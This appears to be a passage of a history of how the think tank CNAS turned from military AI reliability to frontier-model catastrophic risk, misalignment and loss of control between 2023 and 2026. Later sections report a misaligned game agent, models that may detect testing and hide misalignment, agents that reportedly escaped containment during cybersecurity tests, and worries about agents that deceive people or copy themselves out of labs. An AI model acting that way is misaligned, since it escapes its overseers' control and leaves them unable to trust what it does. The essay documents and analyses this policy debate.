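They justified the plan by the risk that irresponsible people would use broadly capable AI for mass surveillance, cyberattacks or new biological weapons. But the early use they found most promising was enforcing export controls, which would also serve competition with China. Fist drew a clearer link to model safety when he told Wired that a developer might be able to deploy a model only if it had scored well enough on a safety test (Knight 2024, *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*). Chips would then control a model's use as well as its training, but these controls would not affect a model that ran on chips without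 them.

### Scharre's forecast of computing power

Two months later, in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024) tried to estimate how long rules based on computing power would remain useful. CNAS had often discussed chips as a source of national strength, but a numerical forecast for the regulation of civilian models was new for the center.

Scharre projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s, developers could train a frontier model with about 1,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Better algorithms would make each unit of computation perhaps another 1,000 times more productive, for a total of one million times GPT-4's "effective compute." Scharre reported that computation was doubling every seven months and algorithmic efficiency every eight to nine months. At those rates, a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, would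 take roughly six years for computation and about seven for algorithms, though he expected rising costs to slow the growth in computation. He relied heavily on data from the research group Epoch.

The same trends help dangerous abilities spread. Scharre estimated that the cost of training a model to any given level falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. Better algorithms alone would account for at least a hundredfold drop, so he estimated that denying a country new chips would delay it from catching up with today's models by two or three years but could not stop it. He concluded that governments should prepare rules before serious harm occurred and limit both computing power and the models themselves, including through export controls on some models.

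CNAS (2024) announced the report with a headline about models "One Million Times More Powerful by 2030." The headline was bolder than the report, which gave a range of dates and measured effective training compute. A millionfold increase in that compute need not make a model a million times more capable.

### Catastrophic and existential risk in *Catalyzing Crisis*

On June 11, 2024, Bill Drexel and Withers published *Catalyzing Crisis*, a paper about AI catastrophes. They argued that officials heard a great deal about present-day bias and future extinction but overlooked the catastrophes in between.

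CNAS's summary of the report separates these dangers by how well governments can respond. Emergencies and disasters need a local or regional response. A catastrophe needs the highest level of state response, and its effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, with large losses of life or economic strength. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization. Officials who plan for crises are familiar with this kind of scale, and it lets them act without first estimating the chance of extinction. Severity also depends partly on the victim, so the same outbreak might be a disaster in a well-prepared country and a catastrophe in a badly governed one.

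Drexel and Withers sorted the causes of AI catastrophe into four dimensions: new capabilities, technical safety challenges, the use of AI in complex systems, and the conditions under which developers work, including pressure from competitors. They listed alignment and loss of control under technical safety challenges, alongside older concerns such as a system's robustness and its vulnerability to deliberate tricks. Loss of control had become a named part of the agenda, but only as one of about twenty causes. Drexel and Withers expected the worst outcomes to come from several causes at once.

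Drexel and Withers also included tight coupling and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, both of which would have fitted easily into Scharre's 2016 study of weapons. Their examples of catastrophe included biological weapons, financial meltdowns and an accidental exchange of weapons fire caused by AI in a command system. The report widened CNAS's idea of AI safety, which still included the reliability of military AI.

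They argued that security officials should care because AI was new, fast-moving and relatively untested, and because many of the possible catastrophes were versions of threats that Washington already ranked highly, such as biological attack and nuclear escalation. They also argued that preventing accidents would protect American competitiveness, since a serious one could turn the public against AI. This argument suited an audience that wanted the United States to stay ahead.

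Drexel and Withers acknowledged that existing systems did not yet significantly change catastrophic risk in any one field, at least not obviously, and saw this as a chance to act early. They also considered a catastrophe especially likely to begin in China, because the Communist Party was hurrying AI development, had handled past crises badly and censored news of accidents. These are good reasons to expect China to manage an accident poorly, but weaker reasons to expect a frontier-model catastrophe to start there, since Fist had noted a year earlier that seven companies, all American, included most of those able to build such models.

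For foreign accidents, the report mostly recommended strengthening American resilience, along with international safety measures where appropriate. Richard Danzig's 2018 report had put more emphasis on helping rivals control their own technology.

### A closer look at biological weapons

In CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks*, released on August 13, 2024, Drexel and Withers applied the same four dimensions to a single danger. CNAS (2024) presented the report as a study of growing expert concern about AI and bioterrorism. The 2023 pieces had mostly cited alarming experiments, whereas this report examined how much AI really helped.

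Drexel and Withers concluded that AI's effect on biological risk had so far been marginal. Even with instructions, a terrorist must obtain materials, carry out delicate laboratory work, keep the agent alive and spread it, and past groups have often failed. Many failures come from experiments that go wrong for reasons a beginner cannot identify. Drexel and Withers worried most about AI that could help find the mistake, because that would shorten each round of trial and error. Laboratories that run experiments for remote customers could remove another obstacle by supplying the practical skill.

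They did not settle the dispute among experts. The less worried pointed to the absence of major attacks despite decades of warnings. Others answered that researchers had already built powerful viruses from materials on sale to anyone. Instead of predicting a date, Drexel and Withers named four developments to watch:

- how well general-purpose models can guide advanced experiments
- how far automated laboratories reduce the need for expertise
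- research on why some people are genetically more susceptible to a disease
- research on engineering viruses precisely

They wanted better screening of orders for synthetic genes and regular tests of models' capabilities at every stage of making a weapon. They thought licensing for specialized biological design tools could wait until those tools approached catastrophic abilities. Such licensing would be narrower than what Withers had supported for frontier models the year before, but it would cover the kind of specialized tool that had raised concern in The Messenger commentary.

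### The reasons the authors gave

Drexel and Withers began their account of the new concern with ChatGPT, which had gained 100 million users in two months and given those users direct experience of advanced AI. This explains why the public and officials wanted to hear about the subject, but it explains the catastrophe theme less well, because CNAS's March 2023 article had discussed ChatGPT without that theme. The experiments cited in the comment to OSTP are a more specific cause. Several used GPT-4 or ChatGPT and dated from 2023, including the one on chemical weapons. But evidence of danger was available before the staff of the Safety and Stability project made much use of it. The MegaSyn result was public in March 2022, five months before CNAS launched the project with an announcement about national security applications.

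Public warnings about extinction probably influenced how Drexel and Withers framed catastrophe more than whether they wrote about it. In the biology report, they cited the May 2023 statement and an open letter from that March calling for a pause in large AI experiments. They did not take extinction as their own starting point. In *Catalyzing Crisis*, they treated the argument over it as a source of confusion and spent much of the report trying to give officials a separate category to work with.

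Government demand fits the timing best. CNAS published its researchers' comments one day after the Senate hearing and within days of the companies' promises, and Fist and colleagues were answering a direct request from OSTP. But OSTP had asked about national priorities in general, and the three authors chose to concentrate on frontier models.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs, which made the work on computing thresholds immediately useful. Withers answered another request for comment, this one from the Commerce Department on models with publicly available weights. On July 18, 2024, staff from the Department of Homeland Security, the State Department and a House subcommittee joined Scharre and Drexel for CNAS's online panel *AI Catastrophic Risks and National Security* (2024), which covered bioterrorism, nuclear command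 and "runaway AI hacking." The officials' presence suggests that parts of the government took the subject seriously, but not that they accepted CNAS's proposals.

### Nuclear weapons and Pentagon testing

The staff had begun to write about frontier models, but the aims of the Safety and Stability project had not formally changed. Scharre's March 2024 report still described the project in nearly the same terms as in 2022, and its aims still included older subjects such as the Pentagon's testing of AI.

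CNAS also worked on military AI questions that did not depend on ChatGPT or on what a private developer might release. In July 2023, the month of its comment to OSTP, it was promoting a report by Jacob Stokes and Alexander Sullivan, with Noah Greene, on five ways that military AI could destabilize relations between the United States and China. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* page lists *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, which warned that without clear guidance the US government might either miss useful applications of AI or adopt ones that weakened deterrence. Another piece urged the government to win wider support for its declaration on responsible military AI.

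### Reactions from both sides

Much of the outside coverage of the 2024 reports relayed their contents without disputing them. The Homeland Security Digital Library summarized *Catalyzing Crisis* in *AI and Catastrophic Risks for National Security*. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, turned Drexel and Withers's biology report, *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks*, into a podcast episode. CNAS was reaching both security officials and people who worried about advanced AI for reasons other than national security.

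*Trusted Chips*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, was more skeptical of the chip proposal. It mentioned governable AI chips as one of several extensions of the loosely defined idea of a trusted chip. According to its subtitle, the whole discussion could distract from solving policy problems. This criticism concerned the proposed remedy and left open the question of whether there was a danger of catastrophe.

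Most criticism of the catastrophe theme addressed the wider debate. The day after The Messenger's commentary, O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, argued at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that AI's risks, and the right policies for them, were often "more evolutionary than revolutionary." CNAS's authors agreed with much of this. Michael Depp, one of the three who wrote to OSTP, had said in July that AI was being added to existing biological and cyber threats. *Catalyzing Crisis* later told officials not to fixate on worst cases. The objection is stronger against the 2023 proposal for a new regulator and licenses, since a problem that grows out of older ones might only require strengthening existing rules. Fist and colleagues had argued that no existing agency covers a model usable in every field, and that several agencies would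 end up overseeing the same developer.

People who put extinction first would make the opposite objection. The signers of the May 2023 statement called for extinction risk to be a global priority, while CNAS (2024) told security professionals to focus on catastrophic risks because these were more likely. But expected deaths also depend on how many people each risk would kill. Extinction would kill about 160 times as many people as a pandemic with fifty million deaths, so its expected death toll would be higher even if it were 100 times less likely.

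Drexel and Withers partly answered this in their report. They considered existential risks more speculative, and thought the AI abilities behind them were further off than those that could cause a catastrophe. Officials can also do more about a threat they already know how to plan for. Some measures, particularly better testing of general-purpose models, would help with both kinds of risk. The difference matters most for loss of control. People worried about extinction tend to treat it as the central problem, while Drexel and Withers listed it as one of several technical challenges.

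## From safety to security in 2025

By the summer of 2024, CNAS staff were writing about catastrophes that frontier models might cause, under a project whose stated aims had hardly changed since 2022. CNAS later renamed the project AI Security and Stability, and by early January 2026 it had also rewritten the aims. Although CNAS dropped the word "safety" from the title, it added misalignment and loss of control, two central worries of AI safety researchers, to the stated aims.

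### When the name changed

CNAS seems not to have announced the name change, but other documents narrow its date to a few months. In July 2024, CNAS presented its panel on catastrophic risks as part of the AI Safety and Stability project. CNAS's staff biography *Josh Wallin* still used that name in April 2025.

The new name first appears in Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*, which lists a June 2025 award to CNAS of $8.3 million over three years for an "AI Security and Stability Program." Good Ventures describes the grant as following Open Philanthropy's support of July 2022. The foundation may have written the title after the award, so the name was not necessarily in use in June. By August 20, however, CNAS was using the phrase in a job advertisement, *Research Assistant / Research Associate, Technology and National Security Program*. The new employee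 would work on AI risks for three years as part of a "Center-wide initiative on AI security and stability." CNAS probably changed the name between April and August 2025, at about the time it renewed its funding.

The project's web page still used the old name on November 1, and the newest report it listed was from May. CNAS (2025) called the work its "AI Security and Stability Initiative" in a December 18 press release about three new hires, and the web page used that name by January 6, 2026.

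CNAS's two reports on frontier AI from the autumn of 2025 are less useful for establishing the date, because they described only the Technology and National Security program, where most of their authors worked.

### Washington's new vocabulary

The change came a few months after a new administration took office with a different view of AI policy. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris. Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* described the speech as a sign that American policy was moving from AI safety to AI opportunity. That June, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had already turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute.

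The Trump administration still recognized some of the dangers that "safety" had covered. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI might soon create "novel national security risks" in hacking and in chemical, biological and similar weapons, as *Tipping the Scales*, a CNAS report on cyberattacks, pointed out (Withers 2025). People could still talk to officials about a model that helps design a pathogen, and they had good reason to call the subject security.

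CNAS gave no reason for the new name in its job advertisements, on the project page or in the December press release. It plausibly wanted a name the new administration would like, though this is only inferred from the timing. The new grant may also have prompted the change, and "safety" had always been an awkward word at CNAS, where it had mostly meant the reliability of military AI. CNAS had also already used the word "security" for the project, writing of AI's "safety and security vulnerabilities" when it launched the work under President Biden. The political climate may well have determined the choice of word, but it does not explain the new aims, which addressed the concerns of AI safety researchers more than the old ones had.

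### The revised lines of effort

CNAS started with three lines of effort in August 2022 and expanded them to five before it changed the web page. The new page lists a different set of five.

| Subject | Launch, August 2022 | Web page under the old name | Web page by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale harm | Catastrophic AI failures | Catastrophic AI failures, including accidents and unauthorized use | Dangerous capabilities, misalignment, loss of control, and risks from competition with China |
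| Computing power | Opportunities for compute governance | What makes computing power easier or harder to control | Keeping American advantage and leverage over hardware |
| Military AI | Better Defense Department processes | Testing and evaluation | How military systems may fail, and policies to make them trustworthy |
| China | None | Chinese decisions on military AI | Chinese decisions and the risks they create for the United States |
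| Russia | None | Russian decisions on military AI | None |
| Economic policy | None | None | Using economic tools to shape how AI develops and spreads |

China was therefore on the list before the new text appeared. CNAS removed Russia and the Transatlantic Security program from the description and added economic policy. Staff would study what drives the spread of AI around the world and whether broader American economic decisions might unintentionally weaken the country's lead.

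The first line changed most. On the old page, CNAS used the word "failures," which fits the pathogen case badly. On the new page, it listed dangerous capabilities in cyber operations, biological weapons, nuclear stability and finance, which covers that case directly. It also listed "risks of future misalignment or loss of control from agentic AI systems," which can plan and carry out a long task with little supervision. Drexel and Withers had discussed alignment and loss of control in *Catalyzing Crisis* in 2024 as two of about twenty causes of catastrophe, and CNAS now made them part of the project's formal purpose.

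Some of this wording appeared before the page did, in the August 2025 job advertisement, which gave three examples of the risks to be studied: help with cyber or biological weapons, "misaligned agentic AI behaviors," and "AI-accelerated AI R&D," the use of AI to speed up research on AI itself. One worry about such research is that each generation of models could help produce the next before anyone has properly tested it. That autumn, CNAS's advertisement for the person who would lead the work, *Fellow / Senior Fellow, Technology and National Security Program*, repeated all three examples. Neither advertisement included the words "loss of control," which CNAS had added to the project page by January.

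The introduction to the page changed too. In the old one, CNAS began with the risk that military AI might fail and recommended confidence-building measures to improve stability "among all nations." The new one began with AI systems that were about to overtake human experts in mathematics, coding and science, followed by competition between the United States and China. It no longer mentioned confidence-building measures, and the aims no longer included the word "catastrophic." The stated purpose became much wider, changing from improving safety and stability "in national security applications" to informing government decisions about the future of AI development.

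On the old page, CNAS asked fairly neutrally which policies would make computing power more or less controllable. On the new page, it promised recommendations to "preserve U.S. advantage and leverage" over hardware and, through hardware, over the most capable frontier systems. CNAS staff had earlier argued separately for staying ahead of China and for governing dangerous models, and the new wording combined these goals. The two can conflict, for example if American companies' chips are the ones that most need controls, and the page did not indicate which should then come first.

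### Drones, chips and cyberattacks

CNAS's 2025 reports covered these subjects. In the first, *Safe and Effective*, released on March 13, Josh Wallin asked how the Defense Department could test AI quickly enough to keep up with the technology and still make sure it was reliable (CNAS, 2025).

Wallin followed it on May 8 with CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), about autonomous systems that may work well alone but badly together. In his opening scenario, set in 2035, a commander sends two armed drones from different manufacturers to attack what looks like a tank. One drone identifies it as an enemy tank, while the other identifies it with equal confidence as a friendly personnel carrier. The enemy is jamming communications, so no person can resolve the disagreement. Danzig had worried in 2018 about interactions between rival countries' systems, but the drones in Wallin's scenario are on the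 same side. Wallin wanted the military to write standards for how such machines behave around one another, similar to the procedures human operators learn, and to use common simulation tools across its testing.

Bill Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry*, published between Wallin's two reports, examined what the contest between the United States and China might change besides military and economic power. CNAS (2025) named four areas: norms of conflict, the power of the state, bioethics and catastrophic risks. Catastrophe, the whole subject of Drexel's 2024 report with Withers, was here one of several consequences of the rivalry.

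Two more reports dealt with chips, one on how to curb the smuggling of AI chips to China and the other, *Global Compute and National Security*, on how the United States could build partnerships abroad for the computing power AI needs. Both fit the new aim of preserving American leverage over hardware.

*Tipping the Scales*, published in September, was the most detailed work of the year on what frontier models might do. Attackers have long had an advantage in cyberspace because they need only one way in, while a defender must protect everything. AI had on balance helped defenders by letting them watch many systems at once and react immediately. Withers gave three reasons this benefit to defenders might not last.

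One was cost, because the most capable models increasingly need a lot of computing power each time they run. For example, if a thorough search for flaws cost $1,000 per system, a company with 10,000 systems would pay $10 million to search them all, while an attacker could pick ten and pay $10,000. The difference is smaller where many organizations run the same software, since one search can protect all of them.

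AI could also make cyberattacks faster. Sophisticated attacks take months to plan and thousands of hours of work, which Withers thought helped explain why they played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An AI system that could carry out a whole attack by itself would remove this limit and leave people less time to calm a crisis. In September 2025 he considered such abilities only just emerging, but he saw rapid progress and no sign of it slowing.

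The last was reliability, the oldest of CNAS's concerns about AI. Withers argued that unreliable AI hurts defenders more, because an attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage loses less when a tool fails. He did not think the outcome was settled. His recommendations included government testing of models' hacking abilities, better security at the companies that build them, more money to enforce export controls, and clearer rules on who is liable when a frontier model causes harm.

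In its December press release, CNAS summed up the year with four of these reports: the two on chips, the one on cyberattacks and the one on interoperability. It left out *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, which had come out only a month earlier and made the fullest argument for managing the risks of advanced AI. One possible reason is that this report had a different funder, the charity Founders Pledge.

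### Risk management as a condition of leadership

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) argued that an administration committed to innovation should still prepare for AI to go wrong. The title looks like a reply to Vance, who had warned in Paris that too much regulation "would mean paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations." They also quoted President Trump, who had spoken of AI's "peril" as well as its promise and wanted "smart" rules.

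Their argument started from the fact that private companies build AI, whereas government laboratories had led the development of nuclear weapons. Companies own almost 94 percent of the AI computing power in the United States, and a handful of them have most of the technical knowledge. Egan and colleagues wrote that these companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage risks to the country. The government is responsible for managing those risks but was still catching up on the technology.

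The technology was also moving faster than policy. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do programming tasks that take a person about five minutes. GPT-5, released two and a half years later, could do tasks that take more than two hours. Officials who act early must rely on projections, but safeguards take time to develop, so officials who wait for firm evidence may have none ready. Egan and colleagues therefore asked the government to build abilities that would be useful whichever forecast turned out to be right. They wanted it to be able to notice new risks, change its policies quickly, and contain the damage when something goes wrong.

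Most of the recommendations were modest:

- CAISI would become the government's lead agency on AI risks, with enough money to do the job.
- Congress would protect employees of AI companies who report dangers.
- The White House science office and the National Security Council would run a joint working group and prepare plans for particular emergencies.
- Government, companies and nonprofits would rehearse their response to an AI incident together, and someone would review each real one afterward.

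The report also recommended working with other countries, including adversaries, on how to respond to incidents, as Danzig had in 2018.

Withers had asked for much more in July 2023, when he, Fist and Depp proposed a new regulator and a license for very large training runs. Now he and his co-authors wanted the government to plan for mandatory testing and information sharing "in case voluntary mechanisms prove inadequate." They may have come to prefer a more limited policy, or they may only have concluded that Washington wouldn't adopt a stronger one.

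The case for doing even this much rested on American leadership. They argued that a catastrophic incident could turn the public against AI and hold it back, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had held back nuclear power for decades. Managing risk was therefore a "prerequisite" for progress. The United States would also have more say over international standards if it took the risks seriously.

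CNAS had already made this argument in *Catalyzing Crisis*, published in 2024 under President Biden, so it did not originate as an attempt to please the Trump administration. It played a supporting role in that report, which was about catastrophe, but the 2025 paper put it in the subtitle, *Managing AI Risks to Drive American Leadership*.

Founders Pledge, the funder, described the same work very differently. *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* said that AI without sufficient alignment to human interests could pose "existential threats," and that governments were unprepared to detect misaligned systems or respond to them. Founders Pledge expected CNAS to look at whistleblower protection, a safety review board and plans for containing AI incidents, and the finished report has close counterparts to all three. Egan and colleagues mentioned loss of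 control only briefly, after cyberattacks and biological risks. The proposals could serve both people worried about extinction and people worried about China, and CNAS addressed the report to the second group. The overlap doesn't mean that Egan and colleagues privately agreed with the funder's reasons.

The argument from leadership works best for accidents that are sudden, visible and likely to anger American voters. It gives less reason to prevent harm that builds up slowly or mostly affects other countries. It is also little help in the hardest choices between safety and speed, when a precaution would delay a company by months in a close race with a Chinese rival.

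CNAS presented the report at an online panel on November 20 (CNAS, *Virtual Event*, 2025). Egan spoke alongside two people well placed to judge whether the administration might accept such proposals: Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of CAISI, and Dean Ball, who had recently been an AI adviser in Trump's White House.

### The turn to loss of control in 2026

CNAS had described misalignment and loss of control as future risks on its new project page, but its writers began to treat them as present risks during 2026.

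In March, CAISI was looking into the risks of AI agents. CNAS responded in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026) that agents now worked for long periods and interacted with one another, often without meaningful human involvement. CNAS described the problem as one of trust, and the paper's title gave equal weight to securing the technology and promoting it.

Two weeks later, on March 24, CNAS (2026) published a report that explained misalignment with an experiment on a simple game-playing agent. Researchers trained the agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. It had learned to go right instead of to get the coin, and both had led to the same result in training. The report's military example was a system trained to win engagements that had learned nothing about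 avoiding escalation. The report added that misalignment is harder to find in a model that may detect that it is being tested.

In 2018, CNAS had explained a similar fault, in which a program circled for points instead of finishing a boat race because its designers had rewarded the wrong thing. The coin example is more troubling for anyone who relies on tests, because the reward was right and the agent passed every trial until conditions changed.

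By summer the examples came from real events. In a July 27 commentary on a cyber incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, CNAS (2026) used the heading "Misalignment Is Now in the Real World." It called the alignment of frontier models an "unsolved scientific challenge" and warned of systems that people could not control, with consequences far worse than a breach.

Scharre's *The AGI Moment* followed on September 21, according to CNAS. It started from the progress of general-purpose AI toward human-level performance. His 2016 study of autonomous weapons had mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI) only in a footnote.

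That autumn CNAS also published *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*. The report opens with disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that their AI agents had escaped containment while being tested on cybersecurity tasks in the summer of 2026. Irreversible loss of control goes well beyond the case of a drone that stops when it runs out of fuel, and is close to the dangers that CNAS had described in 2024 as more speculative and further off than other catastrophes.

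On November 10, 2026, CNAS launched the AI Policy Lab. In a release carried by Targeted News Service, it called the Lab "a major expansion" of more than a decade of work on AI and national security. According to CNAS's *AI Policy Lab*, the Lab combines the center's specialists in technology, defense, world regions and economic security, and brings industry and government together for workshops. The older name remained in the title of one of the Lab's fellows, the associate fellow for AI Security and Stability. CNAS's website now listed the Lab beside its research programs, whereas AI had previously been a project shared among them.

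Loss of control was still a small part of the Lab's work. Of nine publications featured on its page, only *Sovereign Agents* had it as its declared subject. Others covered who would make money from AI, how the armed forces could use AI agents, and how countries outside the United States and China could avoid falling behind. One commentary, written before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, cited calls by leaders of top AI companies for coordinated pacing of frontier AI. It argued that any agreement with China would need verification. The difficulty of verification had also led Scharre and Lamberth in 2022 to consider limits on computing power.

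## The staff and hires behind the change

Paul Scharre has helped lead CNAS's AI work from the launch of the Initiative in 2017 to the AI Policy Lab in 2026. In July 2017, Ben FitzGerald left the Technology and National Security program for a staff job at the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Scharre, who was running CNAS's Future of Warfare Initiative, took over the program. It was very small at the time. *Paul Scharre Named Director of CNAS Technology and National Security Program* (Urwitz, 2017) mentioned only one research associate, Alexandra Sander, and two adjunct fellows besides Scharre. In November 2026, CNAS listed 26 people for the AI Policy Lab, half of them adjuncts.

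CNAS promoted Scharre to vice president and director of studies on April 6, 2021 (CNAS, 2021). He became responsible for the whole think tank's research agenda, publications and research staff. Sixteen months later, CNAS launched the Safety and Stability project, which drew on five research programs. Few people at CNAS were better placed than he was to bring those programs together. He was still vice president in May 2023 and had become executive vice president by December 2025.

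### How Scharre's view of AI changed

In his September 2017 interview with a military journal, Scharre compared AI to electricity, which can kill careless people but is not going to "rise up and kill us all." He expected the next 20 years to bring narrow systems that would be astonishingly good at one task but helpless outside it. He thought more general systems were very likely at some point in the next century and would create "tricky problems."

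By 2023 he sounded more alarmed. "I don't know why more people aren't worried," he told TIME, which put him on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI that year. He worried about hostile states or other bad actors getting powerful systems, and about accidents in industry as well as in war. He said some future systems might be too dangerous to build. He admitted this was a minority view among national security officials and experts, who tend to care most about staying ahead of competitors.

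He explained the change most fully in December 2025, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast. The speed of progress had led him to expect advances sooner. Things he might once have predicted for 2040 were already happening, and he found it "kind of bonkers" to doubt that AI could transform society within a few decades. The 2040 date roughly matches the twenty-year forecast in his 2017 interview, which pointed to 2037.

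He also ranked the dangers differently. Autonomous weapons and drone swarms, the subjects he had built his career on, still worried him, but he told 80,000 Hours that they were "not really the scary stuff." He was more afraid of AI that would let many more people make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks on power grids and water plants. He thought such a catastrophe was probably unlikely but could kill millions or even billions of people.

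Scharre was more doubtful about an AI system taking over a country. He wanted to know exactly how it would happen, and guessed that it would take a more networked society and far more automated armed forces than exist today. He complained that writers on artificial general intelligence often suggest that once machines match people, "magic happens," as if physical limits no longer applied. Still, he wanted leading companies to show how they guard against agents that deceive people or copy themselves out of a laboratory. He had grown more worried about misuse than about loss of control.

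Scharre explained in interviews why he became worried, but the interviews don't establish that he led his staff to the subject. Fist, Depp and Withers proposed licenses for frontier models in July 2023, more than two years before he gave his fullest explanation. He could have encouraged them privately, learned from them, or reacted to the same new models at about the same time.

### The military and China specialists

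The people working with Scharre in the first years mostly studied armed forces, China or the sources of American strength. Gregory Allen became an adjunct fellow in July 2017, just after writing a report on AI and security for Harvard's Belfer Center. Melissa Flagg, the other adjunct, had been deputy assistant secretary of defense for research and was to study how the United States organizes basic research. Elsa Kania, who studied the Chinese military, had published a long paper for the Initiative by the end of November 2017.

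Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had already written with Scharre about autonomous weapons at CNAS in 2015. Martijn Rasser became prominent later, as first author of the 2019 plan for national AI policy. He succeeded Scharre as director of the Technology and National Security program after Scharre was promoted in 2021.

Allen, Kania, Horowitz and Rasser do not appear among the Lab's staff or adjuncts in November 2026. Changes in staff may not fully explain CNAS's change of subject, though, because Rasser, like Scharre, came from the older group and later wrote about the control of frontier models. In 2019 Rasser's main concern was how to keep the United States ahead. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) discusses two leading American models that went offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because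 of the US government.

### The frontier and compute researchers

Tim Fist was the most technical of the new researchers. He had been a senior machine learning engineer, head of product at the consultancy Eliiza, and head of strategy and governance at Fathom Radiant, an AI hardware company. When he moved to an adjunct post in March 2024, CNAS (2024) wrote that he had been a full-time fellow "over the past year," so he arrived around early 2023. CNAS had made compute governance one of the project's aims in August 2022, before Fist arrived. He brought the engineering knowledge to turn that broad aim into proposals about particular chips and training runs.

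Bill Drexel, by contrast, had worked on humanitarian innovation at the United Nations migration agency and on Asian affairs at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, according to CNAS's *Bill Drexel*. He had also driven a rescue boat during Libya's migration crisis and done investigative research in China's Xinjiang region. He was writing for the project by May 2023. His time in Xinjiang probably helps explain why his work on AI catastrophe focused so much on China and how its government handles disasters.

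Caleb Withers, a former policy analyst in several New Zealand government departments, had joined CNAS as a junior researcher by July 2023. He has a master's degree in security studies from Georgetown University and a first degree in economics and information systems. His research came to include policy on computing power and what frontier models can do in biology and hacking.

Janet Egan also came from government. She had been a director in the Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the first director of policy in the country's Office of Supply Chain Resilience. She had worked on 5G networks, foreign interference and critical infrastructure. At CNAS she became deputy director of the Technology and National Security program and studied how governments can use computing power to manage advanced AI.

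Only Fist had built AI systems for a living, and none of the four had come from a laboratory or institute devoted to AI safety. Their backgrounds may have made it easier for them to describe frontier models in terms that security officials already used. They are also evidence against the simple explanation that AI safety researchers moved into a defense think tank and replaced its agenda with their own.

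The group did develop ties to AI safety researchers. MATS, a program that trains people for research on AI safety, describes Janet Egan as a mentor and credits her with turning technical research into points that matter to policymakers (*Janet Egan*). Fist has also been a mentor there.

### Fellowships as a route into policy

AI specialists have also entered Washington through fellowships. The Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship gave fellows training and mentorship and matched them with organizations for full-time work on AI or biosecurity policy. Seven think tanks, not including CNAS, took fellows from its first class of 15. CNAS's biographies of Fist, Withers and Egan mention no such fellowship.

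In November 2025, CNAS announced the AI Policy Leadership Network, a part-time program for experienced people from government, the military, think tanks and industry. Its partners were the Foundation for American Innovation and Horizon, which places fellows in government and think tanks. The Washington Examiner criticized Horizon's reach in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. It pointed to two Horizon leaders' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and in which many people regard AI as a grave danger.

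Some might now extend that criticism to CNAS as a partner, but its staff first proposed rules for frontier models more than two years before the partnership began, so the partnership can't explain why they proposed them.

### Who left, and what continued

Turnover among the frontier researchers was high. Fist became director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, an innovation think tank, and ITIF's *Tim Fist* notes that he is also studying AI chip security for a doctorate at Oxford. Drexel was still publishing at CNAS in spring 2025 and then moved to the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. Hudson Institute's *Bill Drexel* lists his subjects as US-India relations, AI competition with China, and technology in American strategy, and does not include catastrophic risk.

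Egan was still deputy director on August 26, 2026, according to CNAS's *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia* (2026). By November, CNAS listed her as an adjunct. Of the four, only Withers remained on the research staff, with the new title of AI policy researcher.

CNAS published more about loss of control in 2026, even though Fist had gone part-time and Drexel had left. By then the work must have had support from someone other than its first authors, whether senior staff, the funder or newer recruits. Withers also provided some continuity.

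### Military testing and the program directors

Josh Wallin, a fellow in the Defense program, studies how the Pentagon tests AI and whether autonomous systems can work safely together. By May 2023 he was commenting on AI regulation for the project, but his two major reports of 2025 were about military systems. He was still a fellow in November 2026. CNAS therefore kept a specialist on its older subject, military AI reliability, throughout its turn to frontier models, and did not have to take people off one subject to cover the other.

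His program's director, Stacie Pettyjohn, spent more than ten years at the RAND Corporation, a large research organization with close ties to the military, before joining CNAS. CNAS (2024) lists her expertise as defense strategy, military budgets, airpower and war games. Her recent projects listed there cover drones, munitions stocks and nuclear deterrence, and neither list includes frontier models.

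Vivek Chilukuri was directing the Technology and National Security program by March 2024. That program employed Fist, Drexel, Withers and Egan, so its director had more say over the frontier work than the other program heads. Emily Kilcrease directs the Energy, Economics and Security program, whose trade and finance specialists fit the aim, added by January 2026, of using economic tools to shape how AI spreads. Geoffrey Gertz, a senior fellow in her program, and Jacob Stokes, deputy director of the Indo-Pacific program, are also on the project's list of experts.

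### The hires of December 2025

CNAS announced three appointments on December 18, 2025. The most senior, Daniel Remler, had spent three years at the State Department, where he led AI policy in the office of the special envoy for critical and emerging technology and helped write the department's first strategy for technology diplomacy. CNAS had advertised for a fellow or senior fellow that autumn, and Remler may have filled that post.

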